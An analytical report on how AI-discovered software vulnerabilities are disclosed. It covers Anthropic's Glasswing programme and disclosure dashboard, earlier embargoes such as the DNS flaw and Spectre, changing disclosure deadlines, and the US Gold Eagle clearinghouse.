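If p is 0.1%, an invented value, the result is about 5% for 50 members, roughly Glasswing's size at launch, and about 18% for the 200 or so that Anthropic had after its June expansion. Futurism's *Myth or Mythos* mentions possible unauthorised access in the spring, but this concerned the model rather than a leaked finding, so it does not help to estimate p.

Real members differ in how likely they are to leak, and their risks are linked. A phone manufacturer with a large security department is less likely to leak than a contractor with a shared inbox. If many members use the same email provider, one break-in could expose all of them at once. Leaks would then be rarer than the formula suggests, but much larger when they happen.

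A more serious omission is that attackers can find the flaw without any leak. Let r be the probability that an attacker discovers it independently before the patch. The chance that it stays out of attackers' hands is then (1 − r)(1 − p)^n. With p still at 0.1%, the chance that attackers get hold of it is:

| Chance of independent rediscovery | 50 members | 200 members |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 18% |
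| 10% | 14% | 26% |
| 50% | 52% | 59% |

Adding 150 members raises the risk by 13 percentage points if rediscovery is impossible, but by only 7 if there is a 50% chance of rediscovery. In that case, the risk would be about 50% even if only one organisation knew.

There are signs that AI has increased r. The people who handle security reports for the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers, say that several researchers tend to report the same AI-found bug at once, often on the same day. Help Net Security's *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (2026) quotes their conclusion that keeping such a bug private "would protect nobody". Anthropic reported in November that it was seeing more rediscovery as models improved, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. Neither gave a figure, and both mainly see duplicates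 from honest researchers, since attackers who find the same bug don't report it. Far more people scan the Linux kernel than an obscure pump controller, where a flaw may well stay undiscovered for years.

The formula also ignores the users who never got a warning. Suppose a leak would cause total harm H across everyone who runs the software, of which one organisation would suffer h if attacked while unprepared. Warning that organisation adds roughly p × H to the expected harm, because the organisation might leak the information. The warning also reduces expected harm by roughly r × h, provided the organisation can protect itself without a patch. The warning is worth giving when r × h exceeds p × H.

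If r is 10%, an organisation is worth telling only if it accounts for more than 1% of the total harm. If r is 50%, the threshold is 0.2%. A national hospital chain might exceed either threshold, but a single clinic would not. Two thousand clinics could together suffer most of the harm without any one of them qualifying for a warning. Organisers of earlier embargoes did not use this formula, but they tended to tell large companies and leave out small ones.

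### How earlier secrets held up

The software industry had nearly two decades of experience of sharing secrets about security flaws before Glasswing. Four arrangements show how much depends on who is let in and for how long. Two were embargoes on particular flaws, one in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and one in processors. The other two are ongoing: a private mailing list for organisations that distribute versions of Linux, and a Microsoft scheme that gives security companies early details of flaws in its products.

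| Arrangement | Who knew in advance | Length of secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| DNS flaw, 2008 | Sixteen engineers at first, chosen because they could fix or coordinate repairs to DNS software | 99 days from their meeting to the patch, and 13 more for the details |
| Spectre and Meltdown, 2017–18 | Chipmakers, large operating-system and cloud companies, and some of their partners | Just over seven months |
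| linux-distros mailing list, since 2011 | Distributors that meet published criteria and have somebody to vouch for them | Long limited to 14 days per flaw |
| Microsoft Active Protections Program, since 2008 | Security vendors with many customers, under a nondisclosure agreement | From about a day to two weeks before the patch |

The DNS embargo came closest to working as planned. When a computer looks up a bank's web address, a DNS server asks other servers for the matching numerical address. In 2008 many servers accepted any reply that carried the right identification number, one of 65,536 possibilities. Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher, realised that an attacker could trigger repeated lookups and guess the number again each time. A correct guess could let the attacker redirect all the bank's visitors to their own computer. Engineers from the main suppliers met at Microsoft's campus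 on 31 March and agreed on a repair, which they released together on 8 July. The repair varied a second number with each query, so an attacker had to guess both. Because this protects against forged replies in general, the patch did not immediately reveal Kaminsky's method.

Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate in public until he gave a talk in August. One speculated anyway on 21 July and came very close to describing the flaw. The security firm Matasano then published a post, apparently by mistake, that confirmed the guess. Attack code followed within days, while many servers were still unpatched. The sixteen engineers in the original group had kept quiet for fourteen weeks. Matasano was not part of that group and had nothing to repair, but Kaminsky had briefed one of its researchers after the patch came out because the researcher doubted that the flaw was new.

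The Spectre and Meltdown processor flaws were harder to contain. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions come next and running them early. A wrong guess leaves traces in the processor's memory that an attacker could use to read other programs' data, including passwords. Google's security researchers reported the flaws to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. The repair required changes to processors' built-in code, operating systems and cloud services, so the companies agreed to keep the flaws secret until 9 January 2018, far beyond Google's usual 90 days.

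The choice of whom to tell early caused much of the later criticism. Microsoft, Amazon and Apple had months to prepare, while smaller cloud companies and the developers of OpenBSD learned about the flaws from the news. Intel later confirmed to Congress that US-CERT, the government team responsible for warning Americans about computer security, had also learned that way. The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had by then told some Chinese customers, including Lenovo and Alibaba. The CERT Coordination Center, a separate American institute with long experience of such disclosures, had no advance notice either. It first advised the public to replace the processor, which was impractical for nearly everyone, and soon had to revise that advice.

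According to Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer, Intel kept the main Linux distributors apart for months and would not let them discuss the problem, even though they all knew about it. They each worked on repairs separately. The Linux repair then had to go into code that anybody could read. Outsiders noticed an unusually urgent change, and in late December an AMD engineer's public message hinted at the reason. Press reports forced the companies to publish on 3 January, six days early. By then, other research teams had independently found the same flaws without modern AI tools.

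The linux-distros list avoids several of these problems by publishing its rules. An applicant must maintain a distribution that people outside its organisation use, and show at least a year's record of fixing security problems promptly. Members may use what they learn only to protect their own users, and they must do some of the list's work. Whoever reports a flaw must agree to a date for making it public, and somebody must post the details on that date.

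These rules grew out of the failure of the list's predecessor, vendor-sec, which closed in March 2011 after its moderator discovered that an intruder had broken into the server and had probably been reading members' email for weeks. That one break-in exposed every secret that passed through vendor-sec, a kind of shared failure that the toy calculation leaves out. The new list encrypts each message separately for every member. Its short deadline has caused a different problem, because kernel developers sometimes need more than two weeks to write a sound fix. Since 2023, the developers have told people in their guide not to contact the list until the developers have agreed on a fix.

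Microsoft's programme gives makers of antivirus and network-security products technical details of flaws before it releases patches, so that they can start blocking attacks as soon as the patches are out. In 2012, after attack code for a Windows flaw leaked, Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, for breaking its nondisclosure agreement. In July 2025, attackers began exploiting flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, a day before the company released its first patches for them. Microsoft investigated whether the details had leaked from the programme, but has not publicly confirmed that they did.

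Microsoft still changed the rules. That August, it told Bloomberg that members in countries where companies must report vulnerabilities to the government, including China, would no longer get working demonstrations of an attack. They would instead get a general written description at the same time as the patch. Chinese regulations in force since 2021 require suppliers to report flaws in their products to a ministry within 48 hours. A Chinese firm could keep every promise to its American partner and still be obliged to tell its government. The rule therefore restricts members because of the laws they must follow rather than because they are untrustworthy, though it also delays protection for the customers of honest firms.

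### What works for thousands of findings

AI developers have kept the idea that the people who can fix a problem should be told first. Glasswing favours organisations that build critical software, much as Kaminsky chose engineers. Developers have also kept default deadlines. Anthropic can refuse an applicant to its verification programme if somebody could compel that applicant to hand over its access. Microsoft's 2025 rule applied similar reasoning to the details of a flaw.

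A firm duty to publish has carried over less well from existing disclosure practice. A reporter who uses the linux-distros list accepts a publication date. Anthropic has set itself deadlines for the flaws it reports, but accounts of its May terms mention only general norms for partners. A company usually publishes a flaw in its own product when it patches it. If a partner finds a flaw in someone else's product and does nothing, everyone else remains uninformed, perhaps indefinitely.

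Embargoes managed by hand break down first as the number of flaws grows. Kaminsky's group had one flaw to discuss and could meet in one room. Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their first weeks. A half-hour call about each would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of one person's work, before anybody had written a patch. Many of those flaws needed no call, because a company had found them in its own code. But for shared code, somebody has to work out who else uses it, which of them can be trusted and when they will all be ready. Intel and Google struggled to do that for a small family of flaws, even with seven months' notice.

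The risk of a leak also grows with the number of findings shared and the number of organisations that receive them. To use invented figures again, if 50 organisations each received all 10,000 findings, and each had a one in 100,000 chance of leaking any given one, the expected number of leaks would be five. Glasswing never circulated everything to everyone. A sensible rule is that a member should see only the findings that affect software it maintains or runs. Vendor-sec sent every report on the list to all its members, so the intruder received them all too.

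Long periods of secrecy are also ending, at least for software that many people are scanning. Anthropic has cut its standard disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. For bugs found with AI, the Linux kernel's developers publish the fix and a description immediately, but ask the finder to send the code that triggers the bug to maintainers privately. This means nobody has to decide who deserves early notice, though a capable attacker can still use the fix to work out how to trigger the bug.

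Some maintainers think immediate disclosure goes too far. Michael Catanzaro, who ran security tracking for the GNOME desktop project, chose a 30-day window because immediate disclosure could push volunteers to rush a fix, according to Help Net Security's *AI-generated reports push GNOME to shorten its disclosure window* (2026). *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (Fox, 2026), written for the Linux company Red Hat, also defends a process that depends on human judgement and trust.

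Their caution is easiest to justify for flaws like Spectre, where a repair takes months, a rushed one can break machines, and few people are likely to make the same discovery. Such flaws are rare enough for people to negotiate a list of recipients and a disclosure date. For an ordinary bug that the next person with a good model will also find, a short automatic deadline protects more people than a list, because the clinics that nobody thought to include also learn about the bug.

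## How findings reach software maintainers and the public

A disclosure deadline starts running when somebody reports the flaw to its maintainer. Anthropic has not yet reported most of the suspected flaws that its models have flagged in open-source software. By 2 November 2026 the models had flagged 37,966, Anthropic had reported 5,087 to maintainers, and maintainers had patched 629. These figures come from a dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) that covers only the company's own scanning of open-source code, so they exclude the much larger number of flaws that Glasswing partners found in their own systems.

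### From candidate to publication

Any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produces is called a candidate. Anthropic passes candidates to one of six outside security firms. The firm triages the candidate and writes a report on any bug it confirms. The report goes privately to the maintainer, with the flaw labeled as found by AI and a suggested patch included where possible.

If a vulnerability that Anthropic reports before 1 January 2027 has no patch after 90 days, the company aims to publish it. If there is a patch, Anthropic generally waits about 45 more days before releasing full technical details, so that users have time to install the update. A maintainer who is making progress as the deadline approaches can ask for another 14 days. When attackers are already using a flaw, the target drops to seven days. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered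 vulnerabilities*, the company generally accepts the maintainer's view if they disagree about severity.

Anthropic sends most reports directly to maintainers rather than through the outside firms. Some maintainers asked for everything the model found without waiting for a human check, and Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports this way by November. It warns that these reports may contain false positives.

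In October, Anthropic turned this shortcut into a standing service called OSS Scanner, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). Projects that opt in get periodic reports straight from the model. The 90-day deadline doesn't apply to these reports unless Anthropic later validates the finding, and a project can pause them or go back to checked reports only. Anthropic intends the service for teams that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

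The unchecked reports seem fairly good. Penetration testers assessed 97 findings that an early version of the scanner had rated high or critical. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated other findings or known issues, and one was invalid. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL Corporation, which works on a widely used encryption library, said Anthropic's raw reports were as good as those from people, and sometimes better. But many projects that receive such reports, unlike OpenSSL, have no company behind them.

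### The dashboard in May and November

Anthropic launched its vulnerability disclosure dashboard on 22 May. The next day, Coopersmith (2026) copied the main figures to a public security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, which gives outsiders an independent record of them. He also noted that "disclosed" on the dashboard means reported to maintainers, not made public. The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* records the rest of the May figures.

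| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported after outside triage | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without that check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Total reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Projects with reports | 281 | 680 |

Between the two dates, the totals grew by about 91 candidates, 21 reports and 3 patches a day. The share of reports that maintainers had patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the share they had acknowledged fell from 91% to 71%. Maintainers had had less time to respond to some of the newer reports. Anthropic also says maintainers are receiving more security reports than before.

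Findings also wait at Anthropic before they reach maintainers. By November, the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers by that route. Anthropic says many confirmed bugs are waiting because of limited capacity. The backlog is smaller than the gap between those figures, though, because the confirmed findings include duplicates and bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix.

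### How long the backlog would take

The two snapshots allow a rough estimate of how long maintainers would need to catch up. They are 164 days apart, and maintainers patched 629 − 97 = 532 flaws in that time:

532 ÷ 164 ≈ 3.2 patches a day

5,087 − 629 = 4,458 reports without a known patch

4,458 ÷ 3.2 ≈ 1,400 days, or about 3.8 years

This assumes that Anthropic stops sending reports, which it has no plans to do. The number of unpatched reports has instead tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458, and there is no sign that patching has sped up. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) recorded 421 patches on the dashboard around late August, which implies roughly 3.4 patches a day before then and 3.1 a day afterwards.

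This estimate is rough, partly because so many of the reports are unchecked and some will turn out to need no patch. If 12% of the whole queue were invalid or duplicated, as in the test of OSS Scanner, the estimate would fall to about 3.3 years. Less serious findings might be invalid or duplicated more often than the ones in that test.

Uncounted patches could matter more. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, and Anthropic then has to use Claude to look for the fix. If maintainers had made twice as many patches as the dashboard lists at each date, clearing the backlog would take about 1.6 years.

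Anthropic has also revised three of its totals. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that total reports, direct reports and acknowledgements fell between 2 October and 2 November because the company stopped counting some findings it had withdrawn and many it had discovered were duplicates of its other findings. Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026) put the number of unreviewed reports at close to 5,000 in early October, against 3,225 direct reports a month later. If the two figures count the same thing, the number of direct reports fell by more than a third. Maintainers still had to read the duplicates they received, so the revised count is a worse measure of their workload.

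In May Anthropic said that a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, but that figure probably describes only the bugs that maintainers fixed and can't be applied to the rest. The 4,458 outstanding reports come to between six and seven for each of the 680 projects, so a project that fixed them one at a time, at two weeks each, would finish in about three months. Maintainers as a whole are working far more slowly than that, with a backlog of years.

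Security reports also create administrative work. Catanzaro, who tracked them for GNOME, called his role "largely a secretarial duty". According to Help Net Security, he logged reports, closed them, published them at the deadline and requested CVE numbers, using a wiki page he updated by hand. By July, reports of flaws found without AI had become unusual. Some GNOME projects ban AI-generated reports. Most security reports would break that ban, so he planned to stop forwarding security reports to those projects. After more than five years, he decided to stop tracking new reports on 1 November. When he announced this, nobody else was doing the work.

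### What the commitment hashes can prove

Outsiders cannot inspect a flaw while it is secret, so Anthropic keeps a public ledger of hashes, which are short strings computed from documents. It first used hashes in April, and by 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries. Each entry is the hash of a record of one finding. The record includes the project, the location of the bug, a description, the steps to reproduce it, the severity ratings and a separate hash of the code that demonstrates the problem.

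Take the image-decoding library with two volunteer maintainers. A much shortened record of its flaw, with invented field names, might be:

```
{"bug_class":"oob-write","description":"A malformed picture makes the decoder write past the end of its memory","project":"example/imagelib","severity_claude":"high","severity_firm":null}
```

Anthropic puts the fields in a fixed order, removes the spaces between them and runs the result through a standard function called SHA-3-512, which returns a string of 128 characters. If somebody later changed "high" to "critical", the function would return a completely different string. The long description also makes the record harder to guess. If the record contained only a project and a type of bug, an attacker could hash every plausible combination and look for a match on the ledger.

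Anthropic reveals more as the finding moves along:

| Stage | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Before the maintainer knows | The hash and a commitment date |
| After Anthropic sends the report | Also the status, severity ratings and discovery date |
| After the disclosure window closes | Also the project, the type of bug, an identifier and normally the full record |
| Withdrawn before publication | Only the hash and commitment date, struck through |

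Once the record is public, anyone can download it, compute its hash and compare that with the published hash. A match shows that nobody has changed the record since the hash appeared. When the hash appeared is harder to establish, because the commitment date comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed the hash or first listed it. An outsider who wants proof that Anthropic knew about the image flaw in May needs a copy of the ledger saved in May.

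A matching hash also doesn't prove that Claude's "high" rating was right, or even that the flaw exists, since a false positive's hash would match too. Nor does it prove that the ledger is complete. If Claude finds ten flaws in the image library and Anthropic enters only nine, all nine hashes will match when Anthropic publishes the findings, and the ledger will have no record of the tenth. The ledger covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, which is why it has 7,349 entries for 37,966 candidates.

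The number of entries also does not equal the number of flaws. Two descriptions of the same bug produce different hashes, so Anthropic could commit to one flaw twice without noticing. Some of the duplicates it removed in the autumn were of this kind. If Anthropic withdraws an entry before publication, outsiders never see the record behind it and cannot check the reason for the withdrawal.

### VulnCheck's checks

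The most persistent outside checks come from Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data about vulnerabilities. Before the ledger existed, he searched the public CVE records for flaws credited to Anthropic. In April VulnCheck found 40. Of these, 28 were in Firefox, and only one record mentioned Glasswing. The credits are an unreliable measure because each organisation that issues CVE numbers fills in the credit field in its own way.

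In June, Garrity reported in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that the ledger marked only 27 findings as fixed, although Anthropic's announcement mentioned 88 published advisories. The ledger also omitted CVE-2026-4747, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system and the only one Anthropic had identified by CVE number when it launched Glasswing. Ten findings had passed the 90-day deadline without being published.

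The totals still disagreed at the end of the summer. The dashboard then reported 421 patches, while the ledger marked 202 findings as fixed. Anthropic's separate list of CVE numbers had 70 entries, but the main ledger contained 82. For GitHub's identifiers, the counts were 49 and 77. An outsider could trace fewer than half of the dashboard's patches through the ledger. Anthropic's published notes on its corrections do not explain the gap, but the gap does not show that Anthropic invented any patches.

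Garrity also doubted Anthropic's claim that about 91% of reviewed findings were real, because the ledger had more withdrawn or duplicate entries (247) than fixed ones. This is a weak argument because Anthropic withdraws an entry when it edits the text and needs a new hash, and a duplicate can be a real bug. A better reason for caution is that the rate, which had reached 94% by November, counts duplicates and bugs that maintainers probably won't fix, so it overstates how many reports lead to useful repairs. In curl, only one of the five findings was a vulnerability.

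His evidence on severity is stronger. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. Anthropic replies that maintainers apply project-specific rules that Claude doesn't have when it assesses a finding.

Anthropic has since published a more favorable comparison, in which Claude's ratings exactly match the outside firms' for 88% of 1,868 findings. Agreement is much lower for findings that Claude rated critical, with the firms agreeing on 170 of 302. The comparison also includes only findings on the ledger. Among findings that Claude rated high or critical, reviewers had confirmed 62% of those they checked as at least high in May, compared with 96% in the November chart. Claude may have improved, but Anthropic also prioritizes the most serious confirmed bugs, so findings that the firms downgraded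 are probably less likely to reach the ledger.

Garrity counted 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In one earlier case, the security company AISLE had found a flaw in OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report arrived. Users benefit from these earlier fixes. But if another honest researcher could find a bug while it waited in Anthropic's queue, so could an attacker, which is a worry for anyone relying on secrecy.

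Anthropic has corrected some of the record. By November it had added the missing FreeBSD flaw to its list, changed the ledger's dates from Pacific Time to UTC, and replaced a misleading "reported" date on the finding pages with the date of discovery or logging. It now says that it leaves errors visible, so a wrongly published advisory number stays on the page with a line through it, and outsiders can follow the correction. They had less chance to follow corrections in the ledger's first three months, when Anthropic updated it rarely and in bulk, and gave reveal dates that did not match the days the findings became visible.

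### Deadlines when maintainers want more time

Google's bug-hunting team, Project Zero, made 90 days the convention for disclosing bugs. Its reports carried a notice that the details would become public after 90 days, or 30 days after a fix if one arrived sooner (Google Project Zero, 2019). The convention is based on the assumption that whoever found a bug is probably the only one who knows about it, as The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* explains.

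In mid-November 2026 Project Zero and Anthropic both decided that this was no longer safe to assume. GNOME had already shortened its own window in August. The rules now differ in how they treat an unfixed flaw and in what happens after a patch:

| | Publication if there is no fix | Details after a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, reports before 2027 | 90 days | About 45 days later |
| Anthropic, reports from 1 January 2027 | 30 days if high or critical, otherwise 45 | 30 days later |
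| Project Zero | 90 days, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 | On the same fixed date |
| GNOME | 30 days | Once fixed |
| OpenAI | No fixed date | Usually with the maintainer's consent |

Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) gives Project Zero's reasons for dropping the extra month it waited after a fix before disclosing a bug. Attackers can use AI to work out a bug from its patch almost immediately, so the delay mostly gives users a false sense of secrecy. The team also finds several flaws a week in software where it once found a few a year, and no longer has time to negotiate over each one.

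It sets the same deadline for flaws of every severity, on the grounds that serious flaws are no easier for attackers to discover than minor ones. But the expected harm depends on the damage as well as the chance of discovery. Anthropic's shorter deadline for critical flaws seems better suited to overloaded maintainers, because it gives volunteers a reason to fix those flaws first.

A shorter deadline does not necessarily bring a faster fix. If the image library's two volunteers can together repair one flaw every two weeks and Anthropic reports ten at once, they will have fixed six when a 90-day deadline expires, and Anthropic will publish the other four unfixed. With a 30-day deadline, they will have fixed two, and Anthropic will publish eight. In both cases, the volunteers finish the last repair on day 140.

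Now suppose the volunteers ask Anthropic to slow down, as several maintainers did in May, and the company sends one report every two weeks. They meet every deadline. The last repair still arrives on day 140, but the tenth flaw spends 18 weeks in Anthropic's queue before its deadline starts to run. Anthropic's policy allows this, since the company promises not to send a project large numbers of findings without first trying to agree on a pace. Pacing keeps the details from attackers who could not have found the flaw themselves, but it protects users much less against attackers with similar tools, and users don't know that they should switch off the image decoder in the meantime.

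The deadline helps when it makes people work faster. A large vendor can respond by moving engineers to security, but two volunteers probably cannot. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* reports that vendors told Project Zero an abrupt move to 30 days could backfire. They said that unfixed bugs would reach attackers, engineers would repair Project Zero's findings ahead of more severe ones, and some vendors might stop trying. The team kept the 30-day target but phased it in. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicts that maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up".

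GNOME's experience still supports a shorter window. Catanzaro found that maintainers usually resolved a valid report within a few weeks or left it alone until the deadline. If that holds elsewhere, the second and third months produce few fixes and mostly prolong the secrecy. But this is one person's account of one group of projects, and a flaw that requires changing an internet standard can legitimately take longer to fix.

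Anthropic has not yet enforced its own deadline strictly enough to show which side is right. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that in November the company gave maintainers 30 more days to fix high and critical flaws that had already passed 90 days. It will publish those still unfixed from 1 January 2027, according to IT之家's *AI 找漏洞太快*. If maintainers hurry to patch them in December, the deadline will have prompted fixes that private reports alone did not.

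The new policy still has a loophole that Garrity noticed in the old one. Anthropic aims to share details after the deadline or after a patch, "whichever comes first", but it generally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. A critical flaw patched on day 25 could therefore stay partly secret until day 55. The two statements are compatible if Anthropic publishes a short notice first and the full account later, but the policy doesn't specify this.

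OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) does not commit to strict publication dates, and it normally requires the maintainer's explicit permission before anything becomes public. A security engineer reviews every AI-found report before it goes out, whereas Anthropic's direct reports go out unchecked. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that OpenAI expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which might need longer collaboration to fix.

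The image library's two volunteers would be better off under this policy than under a deadline. They could take their 140 days without having eight unfixed flaws published because they were busy. The policy works less well when a vendor stalls. OpenAI can publish without consent if the vendor is unresponsive or careless, if attackers are already using the flaw, or if the public interest requires it. It can also pass the flaw to a government agency or another body that coordinates fixes. But OpenAI decides whether these conditions apply, and outsiders can't tell when a report is overdue because it has no due date. The policy also doesn't commit the company to publishing how many flaws it has reported.

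OpenAI adopted that policy in 2025. Project Zero now considers a newly reported flaw a much greater immediate risk to users than one reported that year, according to Help Net Security. Keeping a flaw secret with no deadline made more sense when others rarely found the same one. If other people's models can also find a flaw, it now looks safer to set a default disclosure date and grant extensions to maintainers who are making progress, provided the company holding the finding also limits how long it waits to report it.

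## How clearinghouses collect and rank findings

Every organisation that searches for flaws keeps its own queue of findings and normally cannot see anyone else's. If Anthropic, OpenAI and a browser company all scan the image-decoding library in the same month, its two volunteers may get three reports of the same bug, with three different deadlines or none. A clearinghouse tries to prevent this by collecting findings from many sources, removing duplicates, ranking the rest and coordinating repairs. The US government opened one, called Gold Eagle, in July 2026. Companies and foundations have set up others, so the clearinghouses now also overlap.

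### Why separate searches produce the same reports

When several programmes scan the same software, they can produce many duplicate reports. Suppose the image library has 20 flaws that current models can find. Four programmes scan it, and each has a 50% chance of finding any given flaw, independently of the others. On average, the volunteers receive 4 × 20 × 0.5 = 40 reports, covering 20 × (1 − 0.5⁴), or about 19, different flaws. More than half the reports are therefore duplicates, which the volunteers can identify only by reading them.

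A clearinghouse that removes duplicates after the scans would send the volunteers 19 reports, covering every flaw the programmes found. It could instead arrange beforehand for only one programme to scan the library, which US officials call deconfliction. That saves the cost of three scans, but the remaining programme finds only 10 flaws and leaves the other nine for somebody else to find, perhaps an attacker. Deconfliction makes more sense when the programmes use the same model, because they then tend to find the same flaws.

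In the test of Anthropic's OSS Scanner, almost none of the serious findings were invalid, but about one in nine was a duplicate or already known. If other scanners perform similarly, a clearinghouse would save maintainers more time by filtering out duplicates and known issues than by filtering out invalid reports.

### From intake to release

A clearinghouse needs enough detail about each finding to act on it. On the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, the reporter names the product and the version tested, describes the flaw, adds a demonstration if possible, and explains what an attacker would need to exploit it. Reporters can use a pseudonym. One form can cover several flaws in the same product, but it accepts only a single file of up to 10 megabytes, so it suits a researcher with one flaw to report better than a company with thousands.

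Matching is difficult because two reports of the same bug rarely look alike. One might describe an image that crashes the library, while another points to a missing length check several functions earlier. The clearinghouse can compare the code cited in each report, or the functions that were running when the library crashed. A stronger test is to patch the flaw described in one report and see whether the other report's exploit still works. If the clearinghouse misses a match, a volunteer spends time reading a duplicate. Wrongly merging reports of two different bugs is worse, because volunteers may close both reports after fixing only one bug.

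To validate a finding, an analyst or an AI model runs the demonstration on an isolated copy of the software. Ranking comes next, and here a central body has a real handicap, because the damage depends on who runs the software. Suppose a clearinghouse has to rank the image flaw against a flaw in a payment server, and it has only a hospital and a bank to consider. All the figures are invented:

| | Image library | Payment server |
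|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attack this month | 5% | 20% |
| Damage to the hospital if attacked | 100 | 10 |
| Damage to the bank if attacked | 5 | 100 |
| Hospital's expected damage | 5 | 2 |
| Bank's expected damage | 0.25 | 20 |

The total expected damage is 5.25 for the image library and 22 for the payment server, so a single national list would put the payment server first, which is the wrong order for the hospital. Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, a post by the disclosure expert Katie Moussouris, makes the same objection using CISA's own directive on prioritising updates. By her count, two and possibly three of the directive's four criteria are subjective and specific to each organisation. A clearinghouse could avoid much of the problem by publishing its estimate of the chance of attack and letting each organisation estimate the damage itself. Governments can add to the first estimate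 because their intelligence agencies watch what foreign hackers and criminals are after.

Assignment means working out who can write the fix and who else ships the code. This step would help the hospital-scanner firm, which nobody thought to tell about the image flaw. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* describes the 2021 crisis over Log4j, an open-source logging tool. CISA and private companies spent months finding and repairing the software that contained Log4j, because few commercial vendors document the open-source code they use.

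The last step is public disclosure. According to its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, CISA wants to disclose the flaw at the same time as the supplier and the person who reported it. Because three suppliers ship the image library, disclosure must either wait for the slowest supplier's fix or leave that supplier's customers unprotected until the fix is ready.

### What the June order created

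Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". According to the text in the Federal Register, it should coordinate scanning so that efforts don't conflict, find and validate vulnerabilities, and prioritise repairs and the distribution of patches. The clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, is therefore supposed to look for flaws itself as well as receive reports. Treasury had to consult the National Cyber Director, CISA and the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War), acting through the director of the NSA. The section sets aside no money, and the whole order is subject to available appropriations.

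The clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, launched on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline for forming it. Treasury manages it, CISA contributes its disclosure programme, and the Defense Department supports the work. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross presented it to the press. In its announcement, the White House (2026) said that Gold Eagle had already begun collecting and prioritising vulnerabilities from across industries. It did not give the number of reports or patches, or name the open-source partners and infrastructure companies that it said had helped build the system.

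The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* quotes an official as saying that a team of government and industry engineers would triage and fix the flaws. Anthropic's Mythos would help find them. The Commerce Department had lifted its export controls on the model two weeks earlier. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* also reports that officials expected Anthropic to take part. Gold Eagle's administrators had started collecting findings while they were still creating a way to distribute them without leaks.

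Participation is voluntary, and Gold Eagle cannot order a company to fix anything. If the scanner firm ignores a warning about the image library, the clearinghouse can remind it, tell its customers or make the flaw public. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* cites laws that let the agency receive information about flaws in critical infrastructure and set procedures for coordinating disclosure. CISA can also issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, but these generally do not apply to private companies, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. A company or volunteer cannot demand help from Gold Eagle either, because the order creates no rights enforceable in court.

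*GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), an alert from another law firm, K&L Gates, reported on 29 July that the government had not yet issued guidance on how companies could join, how it would keep reports confidential or how it would rank them.

### VINCE and its successor

The Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE) is a platform where people who report a flaw, the suppliers who must fix it and the coordinators can all work on a case. The CERT Coordination Center, part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has run it since 2020 with CISA's sponsorship. Several press reports of the launch call it "VINTS", which sounds nearly the same when spoken aloud.

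Officials also described VINCE as Gold Eagle's intake system, and in July Cybersecurity Dive called it the core of the programme, open to reports from anyone. CISA gave a different account on 14 August. According to ExecutiveGov (2026), CISA said that Gold Eagle takes in AI-generated reports in bulk, validates them and removes duplicates. Reports that meet the standards for coordinated disclosure then become cases in VINCE. CISA told people to keep submitting ordinary reports directly to VINCE. On this account, Gold Eagle screens AI-generated reports before they reach an older case-management system, a more modest role than the "new operational model for cyber defense" in the White House announcement.

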